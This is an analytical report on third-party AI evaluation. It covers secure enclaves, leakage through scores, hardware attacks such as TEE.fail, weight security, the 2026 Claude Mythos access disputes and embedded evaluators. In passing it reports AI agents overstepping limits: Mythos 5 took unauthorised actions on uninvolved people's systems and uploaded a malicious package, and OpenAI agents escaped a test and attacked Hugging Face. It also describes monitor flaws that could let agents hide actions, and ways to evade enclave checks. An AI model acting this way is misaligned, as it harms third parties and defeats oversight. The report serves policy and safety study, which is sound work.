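This method only shows whether two objects match, so evaluators could not use it to search for dangerous capabilities. An AI agency might still want to know whether the model a company released is the one evaluators tested. Cryptographers can already produce zero-knowledge proofs that a particular model gave a particular answer, but for large models, producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

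### The 2024 trial

A secure enclave resembles the Trilateral Initiative's information barrier, but it protects secrets on both sides. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data without seeing it, tried one with staff from UK AISI and the AI company Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues reported the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model made by OpenAI, as a stand-in for its own models. UK AISI supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, as a stand-in for its confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip. The trial had five steps:

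1. Each side put its files on its own server, together with a fake version in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test code using only the fakes.
3. Both organisations read the code and the rules for using it, then signed their approval. Anthropic could see how the test worked but not the questions.
4. The enclave produced a signed report of the software it was running, called an attestation, which each side could check.
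5. The two servers sent the real files to the enclave over encrypted connections. It ran the test, sent the result only to the researcher who had started it, and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent nearly all the time agreeing what to run, which the trial's organisers considered the main thing they had measured. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives the running time as "under two hours", which is consistent with these timings.

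The trial fell well short of a test of a frontier model. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its largest version has about 1.5 billion weights, while the largest models now have a trillion or more. Five questions cannot show whether a model is dangerous. The trial also did not hide the model's architecture from the researcher, as a company would insist on doing for its own models.

Beers and Toner nevertheless concluded that companies could no longer use security or intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. They said that scaling up needed a lot of engineering but that the foundational research was done. This was too optimistic, because Trask and colleagues had left two problems for future work, protecting the model's architecture and preventing leaks through the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster. A company could reasonably have refused until somebody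 solved both. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later acknowledged that the trial had not reached its central goal of having two organisations protect their real secrets.

### The 2026 tests with real secrets

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August that outside evaluators had tested Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with confidential prompts. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran one evaluation with prompts from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

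Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explained in *Double Blind Evals* that the manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip used for enclaves. The chip derives a key for signing reports from this number. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. This temporary key disappears when the enclave stops.

Encryption would do little to protect the questions if the software inside the enclave sent them to Google. The chip therefore computes a hash of each layer of software as that layer loads, then signs the list of hashes. A user can rebuild the same software from its public source code and check that the hashes match before sending any data. The user also includes a new random number in the request for the list, so that nobody can pass off an old list as a new one.

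This works only if each party can read the other's code, but Google's code for running its models is a trade secret, and evaluators may want to hide their methods. Each side can therefore black out parts of its code if software can confirm that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list can include functions that multiply numbers, but not functions that send data over a network. A reader then knows that the hidden code cannot send anything out, without knowing what it calculates.

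The evaluators could not inspect everything because Google's code depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, and AVERI accepted this. The hashes were also less informative than they should have been, because outsiders could not reproduce some builds of the operating system. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation.

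Google's double role matters because Trask and colleagues describe an enclave as safe if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. Trask and colleagues and Isaac and colleagues both say that Google "cannot see" the prompts. That is too strong if it means Google could not have seen them even with a determined effort, but it is fair as a comparison with ordinary testing, in which evaluators send their prompts to the company in plain text. Running the enclave on a competitor's cloud would remove part of the problem.

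The test was also small, running on one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at 8 bits each, would need at least 13 of these chips just to hold the weights, plus encrypted links between them. The 2026 paper names clusters of this kind as the next milestone. The paper describes the method but gives no scores for Gemini, so it offers no evidence about how safe the model is.

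Other groups are adopting the approach. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the secrets of both AI developers and data owners.

### How much a score can reveal

If only a score leaves the enclave, the number of possible scores limits how much anyone can learn from each run. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the enclave reports only the number of correct answers. There are 201 possible scores, from 0 to 200, so each run reveals at most log₂(201), or about 7.65 bits. A thousand runs reveal at most about 7,650 bits, which is less than a kilobyte.

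A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each take up 8 trillion bits, or about a terabyte. A thief who fully controlled the score and used it to smuggle out the weights would still need about a trillion runs. An agency that strictly limited what left the enclave would not have to worry much about losing a whole model this way.

The same number of bits can be enough to steal a small secret. Suppose a thief had already copied the encrypted weights and needed only the 256-bit key. If he could slip in test code that read the key and encoded it in the scores, 34 runs would be enough. A 100-character sentence about how the company trained the model would take about 105 runs, or fewer if he compressed it. Both sides therefore have to check the code even when the output is tiny.

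Code that works as intended can also leak a secret if someone can keep changing the question. If inspectors in the Trilateral Initiative had known that an object contained up to 4 kg of plutonium and could have reset the threshold for each test, they could have checked first whether it contained more than 2 kg, then halved the remaining range with each answer. Ten answers would have given them the mass to within about 4 grams. An evaluator who could run new one-question tests at will could narrow down a fact about a model in the same way.

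Developers can also exploit scores. According to Trask and colleagues' 2026 paper, one frontier company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one. Picking one version out of 27 takes fewer than five bits of information, yet it inflates the result even if the questions are hidden, because the top score partly reflects luck.

Sometimes a single bit is the whole secret, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

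An agency could fix the questions and thresholds in advance, limit each model to a few runs and round the scores. Each precaution would lose some evidence. Rounding to the nearest ten, for example, would limit the output of a run to at most 4.4 bits, but it would also hide a model's improvement from 96 correct answers to 104.

### Tests that need more than a score

Many of the most useful tests cannot be scored automatically. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but a person has to read a 500-word explanation of how to culture a virus to judge whether it would work. In the Gemini test, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's outputs and judged them. This kept the answers from Google, but it gave human evaluators the kind of material that an agency would need to protect.

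Letting the evaluators read the answers would also release far more than the few bits in a score. Two hundred answers of 500 words come to about 600,000 characters, which is more than half a million times as much information. A second model inside the enclave could mark the answers instead, but the developer would have to accept its judgement, and the evaluators could not see its mistakes unless they read some of the answers.

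Experienced evaluators also adapt as they go. If a model refuses a request, they read the refusal, guess what triggered it and try again. This would be very slow if both sides had to approve each piece of code before it ran. That approval process might suit a standard test that the agency repeats on every model, but people would still need to work with the model directly to find unexpected capabilities.

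AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, are hard to test in an enclave. A test of an agent's hacking skills may need websites to attack, other software and perhaps internet access, but the enclave is safe partly because its software cannot send messages out. Evaluators could put imitation websites inside the enclave, but every extra program is more code to check and another possible way for information to leak.

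Trask and colleagues speculate in the 2026 paper that enclaves could make it safer to test very capable models. They suggest that if a model tried to change its own weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop immediately. But by their own account, the chip computes the hashes as the software loads, and an administrator with a remote login could alter the code afterwards. A model that found a flaw in the running software might be able to do the same. Catching such a change would require continuous monitoring as well as a check at the start.

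An enclave also does not show that the company gave the agency the right model. A developer could submit a harmless version and release another. The agency could record a hash of the weights it tested and ask for proof that the released model has the same hash, but checking this requires access to the company's computers. An enclave cannot make a company or its government agree to a test, which was the obstacle in the 2026 disputes over foreign evaluators' access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Beers and Toner note that OpenMined's system lets the model's owner reject any request, and they suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important ones.

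### Trusting the chip

The enclaves in these trials relied on chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, all American companies. If a manufacturer kept a copy of the secret numbers, or a government forced it to, someone could imitate a genuine enclave and collect whatever users sent to it. A Chinese developer would have good reason to worry about this, and an American developer would worry just as much about a Chinese chip. The Trilateral Initiative also faced the problem of who should build the machine.

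Physical access is another weakness. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by inspecting the memory hardware. In October 2025, however, academic researchers in the United States published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment. They put a probe between a server's memory and its circuit board. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so patterns in the encrypted traffic revealed information. The researchers used these patterns to recover signing keys and forge attestations. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against such physical attacks, so an enclave also needs guards that both sides trust.

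Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reached a cautious conclusion about how much of this technology is ready. Their working paper, which had not yet gone through peer review, considers how states could check one another's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips;
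- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

Baker and colleagues thought the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, although how well these layers work depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they lie. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research advances. One unsolved problem is how to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design, so that inspectors could find a hidden back door. The paper also calls for small computing clusters that rival states could guard jointly, which would help against attacks like TEE.fail.

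Besides testing declared models, Baker and colleagues write, states would have to verify that each model's history was accurate, that known data centres had no undeclared uses and that nobody had hidden a data centre. Even a perfect enclave would not help find a model that a government had trained in secret.

### If an agency held a copy of the weights

The alternative to an enclave is to give evaluators a copy of the weights and protect that copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

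| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources of the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
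| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An agency with a copy of a leading model would probably need SL5. The Russian officers who tried to hack the OPCW were probably after reports on chemical attacks, and the model's weights would be worth much more to a rival government.

Nevo and colleagues thought that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would take years and probably help from national security agencies. An international body would have to get that help from a member state that might want the weights itself, so it would be safer for the body not to hold frontier model weights. Models whose weights are already public would not need this protection.

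If an agency did have to hold a copy, it could limit the speed of every connection out of the building. At one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about 93 days to leave, giving guards time to notice. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the agency would also need searches at the door and a rule that nobody enters the computer room alone.

An enclave on the developer's premises would avoid most of this expense, because the weights would stay where they already were. The agency would still have to protect its test questions and findings. These would fit on a USB drive, and state hackers would want them, so SL4 seems a sensible minimum for the computers that hold them.

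## Claude Mythos: foreign evaluators' access to a restricted model in 2026

An enclave can protect the secrets of a developer and an evaluator once they have agreed to a test. In 2026 ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, spent months seeking an agreement to test Claude Mythos, a series of models from the American company Anthropic. UK AISI, the British institute that had supplied the questions for the 2024 enclave trial, tested Mythos from the start but could not get the newest version in September. The EU had a legal power to demand access and Britain had good relations with the companies, but access for both depended on what the US government would allow.

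### Mythos Preview and the contractor breach

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first version, Mythos Preview, to a limited group of companies and institutions. It warned that the model was too good at finding software security flaws for a wider release (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). The recipients belonged to Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme meant to help defenders find flaws before attackers had similar tools. By early June about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access.

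UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and a newer version in May. It used two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a tester tries to break into. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the May version completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. ENISA could read these results but could not run tests of its own.

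Some people gained unauthorized access to Mythos almost immediately, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors already had some access to the company's systems. Hackers had recently stolen data from Mercor, a firm that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, and that data helped to show how Anthropic named and stored its models. The worker used it to guess Mythos's online location, then let colleagues in. They reportedly asked the model only for harmless things, such as simple websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them.

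The unauthorized users reached the model with a contractor's credentials and a predictable address, without needing the model weights. Software that monitored for hacking requests would have missed them because they were making websites. An AI agency whose evaluators log in from outside could prevent this by tying each account to one named model, so that guessing another model's address would not give access. It would also have to consider the security of its suppliers' suppliers, since Mercor's attackers got in through a compromised open-source tool, two steps away from Anthropic.

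### ENISA's wait

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, asking that ENISA be given access to the model. They warned that EU cybersecurity rules were unprepared for the new hacking tools, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model, which could find and exploit software flaws, as LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

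Anthropic told the Commission around the end of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) prematurely described ENISA as the first EU agency to get the model. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source who said the two sides still had to agree on a framework that guaranteed "secure access" on the European side.

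Before they agreed, the US government intervened. On 9 June Anthropic had released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, had some of them lifted. On 12 June Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive used export controls, the laws that let a government restrict which technology reaches foreigners. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use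 of American export controls against a specific frontier model.

Officials feared that someone could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company found a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In its view, the technique in the report revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders judge. An AI agency that wanted a government to act on a secret finding would need to show the developer enough of it to respond. Otherwise the developer would have to guess what the finding was, as Anthropic did.

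The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic announced the end of the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the company had promised to let federal authorities examine its frontier models for weaknesses before release.

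ENISA was still waiting for access on 1 July, when the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier.

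About 101 days passed between the offer of 1 June and that confirmation. The export controls were in force for 18 of them, so they can't explain most of the delay unless Anthropic remained nervous about foreign users after the controls ended. The talks on secure access probably took up much of the rest, but neither side has published the conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether ENISA was slow to meet them or Anthropic was slow to state them. The Next Web also pointed out that nobody had said which configuration ENISA received. Testers would learn much less about what an attacker could do with a stolen copy from a version with its safeguards on.

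### What the AI Act allowed

From 2 August 2026 the European Commission could enforce the EU's AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 of the Act contains the power to evaluate a model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can use it if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying. It can also use it to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. An evaluation would go roughly like this:

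1. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its own tests and safeguards.
2. The office consults the AI Board, on which the member states sit.
3. The Commission sends the developer a request that gives its legal basis, purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for refusing.
4. The developer provides access through a programming interface or other technical means, which can include source code.
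5. The office tests the model or appoints independent experts to do it.

A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, and public and national security when they handle the information they obtain. They may ask only for data that are strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need them. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate secrecy.

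Article 78's minimum-information rule is similar to the one chemical inspectors follow, but the article is much less detailed than the OPCW's confidentiality policy. It has no classification levels and no commission to hear disputes over a breach. It protects a dangerous-capability finding only in general terms, as a matter of public security. A developer would have to consult the detailed arrangements for the evaluation to learn how many people would read its test results.

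This power did not settle the Mythos dispute for several reasons, the most obvious of which is timing. Anthropic announced the model in April, and the Commission could not fine anyone before August. In May, a spokesperson said that the Commission would make sure it got access once the powers began, if it needed to, but Anthropic could wait until then.

The Act also reserves this power for the Commission, and the body that wanted to test Mythos was ENISA. ENISA got the model through a voluntary arrangement, like any member of Project Glasswing. Article 78 may therefore not have covered its tests, although the EU's founding treaties forbid officials to disclose business secrets even after they leave office. The Commission could in principle have run its own evaluation, but the AI Office had begun enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web.

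The Act covers models that a developer places on the EU market, so a company that showed a model only to selected American firms could argue that the Act did not cover it. This argument is weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic sold the same underlying model worldwide as Fable 5. The Commission could say that it was evaluating Fable 5 and needed to see it without the safeguards. It would have a much weaker case for access to a model that a company used only internally.

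The hardest problem was American law. If the Commission had demanded Mythos 5 in the second half of June with its full powers, Anthropic could not have handed it over without defying the US government. The EU can fine a company, but a wilful breach of US export controls can send individuals to prison for up to 20 years. The Commission can also order a model off the EU market, but that would not have threatened Anthropic during the weeks when it had withdrawn Mythos from everyone.

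Chemical inspections avoid this conflict because the duty to admit inspectors falls on the state where the plant is. India has promised the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to let the OPCW into Indian factories, so an Indian company that admits inspectors is obeying its own government. The AI Act puts the duty on the company alone, and the United States has made no promise to let Europeans test American models. An international AI agency would have the same weakness if its founding treaty bound only developers.

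Still, the Commission's power may have helped. ENISA's access came within six weeks of the date when the Commission could start imposing fines, and OpenAI provided Astra in about a week. The Commission has not said whether legal pressure made the difference. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before fines became possible, so it was willing by then, and the offer could have led to access in September without any law. The Next Web wrote that a voluntary arrangement that took five months set a very different precedent from a regulator using its powers.

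ENISA has since turned to the French company Mistral. In October it was testing Mistral's models for their ability to find, fix and exploit software flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). American officials cannot stop these tests, which will give ENISA's staff practice but reveal little about what Mythos can do.

### Britain's July tests

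Anthropic wanted UK AISI's help during the first half of the year, and this served the institute better than a legal right to access would have. The institute was among the bodies that spent weeks trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch.

In July AISI ran a cybersecurity test on Mythos 5, during which the model used false identities and took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, on systems belonging to people uninvolved in the test. AISI published an account in August. Anthropic then explained that the model's safeguards were deliberately removed for the test and that it was given internet access, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reported that the company called the behaviour severe in late October.

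Evaluators had good reasons to test the model without safeguards and with internet access. Safeguards hide what a model can do, and evaluators cannot observe how an agent would behave on the internet without giving it access. But the people whose systems the model touched had not agreed to take part. Confidentiality rules would not have protected them, since the harm came from the model's actions, not from a leaked file.

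Anthropic's own record was no better. On 9 September it published an assessment showing that four of its models had reached the open internet during evaluations with faulty settings, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Internet access was a mistake in those cases, but the AISI test suggests that correct settings are not enough, and that an agency should use imitation websites unless a test needs the live internet. When it does, evaluators could monitor every outgoing message and have a person approve anything that would change someone else's system, though this would slow the test considerably.

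Anthropic withheld its next model from Britain a few weeks after AISI's report. There is no evidence that the July test was the reason, and the events of September suggest a different cause.

### Washington asks to go first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to vetted American organisations. UK AISI was not among them, the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company gave no reason. The British government responded by pointing to AISI's recent testing of GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which did not address AISI's lack of access to Mythos.

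Officials in London privately feared that the institute would stop receiving the most advanced models, and some suspected Washington was behind the decision, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. He added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early test of Astra is consistent with that last claim only if American officials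 had already finished testing the model.

Most reports described a request, not a legal order like the one in June. Anthropic seems to have complied anyway. It had spent the summer repairing its relations with the government and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it probably had strong reasons to agree.

The timing embarrassed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. He had met Donald Trump at the United Nations two days before the report and spent the week promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

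The request lasted at most a few weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed it after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This does not settle whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, which had already been released.

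Narayan confirmed the agreement in a speech the next day. When Bloomberg asked how long it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. Britain announced another £120 million for AISI on 24 October. The money should keep AISI's tests good enough for companies to want them, but it can't guarantee that Washington will maintain the agreement.

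### Who can refuse an international evaluator

An international AI agency would need consent from both the developer and the host state to access a restricted model, and either could refuse by citing weaknesses in the agency's security. A version of each refusal occurred in the Mythos case.

A developer can fairly argue that every extra login to a model like Mythos gives intruders another way in. The April intruders got in through a contractor, and an evaluator who needs the safeguards off has a more dangerous login than most customers do. The developer also has to answer for the harm if someone steals that login. If ENISA had lost its credentials in June and criminals had used them to attack hospitals, few people would have blamed ENISA alone.

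This argument would be more convincing if Anthropic had kept Mythos to itself, but it had already given the model to about 200 firms, and the people who broke in had worked for a contractor, not a government evaluator. It is hard to see why ENISA would be a greater risk than all of those firms, unless its systems had a specific problem that nobody has described. A developer also benefits from choosing its own examiners, because it can exclude one that might embarrass it before a share sale. An agency could allow security objections only if the developer named the requirement that the evaluators had failed. The agency could then fix the problem and return, and it would treat a refusal without a reason as a refusal to be tested.

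The host state has a stronger case, because its concern goes beyond one company. A model that finds flaws in common software can find them in that state's power stations, and a foreign government that tested it could keep the flaws for its own spies. Governments have used international inspections for spying before, as the United States did with UNSCOM. Giving American officials access first gives them time to repair their systems before anyone else learns of the flaws.

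But other countries run the same software and are exposed while they wait. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A government that hears about a danger late also starts repairs late, and repairs are slow. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reported that in a survey for ENISA, 45% of the providers that manage IT services for other organisations took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems.

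The quality of a host state's review also depends on its reviewers. The American testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had been asked to report informally to the White House, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If other evaluators have to wait for a centre this small to finish, any delay there will delay them too.

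The short review period makes this worse. A White House order created a voluntary scheme in which companies share models with the US government up to 30 days before release, according to CyberScoop. If American officials took 20 of those days, a foreign evaluator who started after them would have 10 left. Two reviews of 20 business days each, the length that the EU's code of practice favours, would fit into 30 days only if they ran at the same time. A short head start for the host state seems defensible if it has a fixed end date, but an open-ended one amounts to a veto over foreign evaluation.

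Nationality rules would hurt an international agency far more than they hurt UK AISI. If an agency had 100 evaluators, 15 of them American, an order like the one in June would stop the other 85 from using an American model, even in the developer's San Francisco offices. Bringing the evaluators to the model, or running the test in an enclave, protects the company's secrets but might not satisfy a rule about who may have access. The founding treaty would have to oblige host states to license the agency's staff in advance, perhaps while giving those states a limited right to object, like the one states have over IAEA inspectors.

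Weak security at the agency itself is the remaining reason to refuse access, and a sensible one. Evaluators who keep attack transcripts on a poorly protected network put other people at risk, and the July test shows that they also have to contain the model. A responsible agency would sometimes have to postpone a test until it had the right equipment.

However, the developers are poorly placed to insist on very high standards. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report of 4 December that put the leading AI companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is too low to stop a state's hackers. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, had said much the same in October.

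An agency needs strong security even if the companies' security is weak, since a thief has to find only one way in. But a company can't reasonably demand that evaluators protect a login better than it protects the model's weights. Security requirements for evaluators should depend on what they hold, which will rarely include the weights.

Whoever writes the security standard can use it to exclude evaluators. A developer could change the requirements whenever an unwelcome evaluator came close to meeting them. If the richest states write the standard, evaluators from poorer countries may never qualify, and an agency staffed only by Americans, Britons and a few others would have trouble convincing other countries. The conditions for ENISA remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether either happened there. An agency could publish its security requirements before requesting any model,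 pay for members' evaluators to meet them, and have an outside body check the results. It could also ask each developer to hold its contractors to the same rules, which might have kept out the worker who guessed the address in April.

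## Evaluators inside AI companies: the 2026 dispute over what they may publish

Government institutes such as UK AISI mostly work outside the AI companies whose models they test. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. These evaluators can learn things they could not learn from the finished model alone, such as how the company trained it and how staff use it before release. They also see far more trade secrets, and in October the evaluators and the companies argued over what the evaluators could publish.

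### The September pledges and the October talks

The pledges followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as a first step. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access", and within days his company endorsed "editorial independence". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document that includes independent evaluation but no method for carrying it out.

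In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published. According to two people familiar with the talks, the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's pledge. The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said measures under discussion to prevent this would let company employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and let the companies bar anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

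An observer can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen but not from remembering what it showed. The serious drawback is that an engineer who knows about a skipped safety test will probably not describe it in front of a colleague whom management has sent. The bar on working at two companies would reduce accidental leaks, though an evaluator could still move to a rival when the first job ended. It would also limit the use of scarce evaluators, since the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The bar would also make it harder to compare companies, which is useful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used models and information from the companies that took part.

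METR addresses the same worry by limiting how much any one member of its staff knows. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. METR disclosed in August that outside attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

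Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

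These answers do not contradict much of the Reuters story. A company can control how much of the supporting evidence readers see without changing an evaluator's conclusions. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what is confidential, it can effectively veto what the evaluator publishes.

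OpenAI had not always followed the practice it described. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several flaws, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Withholding security flaws is defensible, at least until the company has fixed them, but readers can't tell whether the redacted passages describe such flaws or something merely embarrassing.

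METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. The researchers said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their drafting and redaction decisions. This admission is more troubling than the visible redactions, because readers cannot tell what the evaluators chose to leave out.

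### Anthropic's three levels

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the announcement.

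The first two categories protect customers and the company's ability to get frank legal advice. Architecture, by contrast, could matter to METR's work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's team is also walled off from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

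METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels, which Reuters described as follows.

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None named |
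| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

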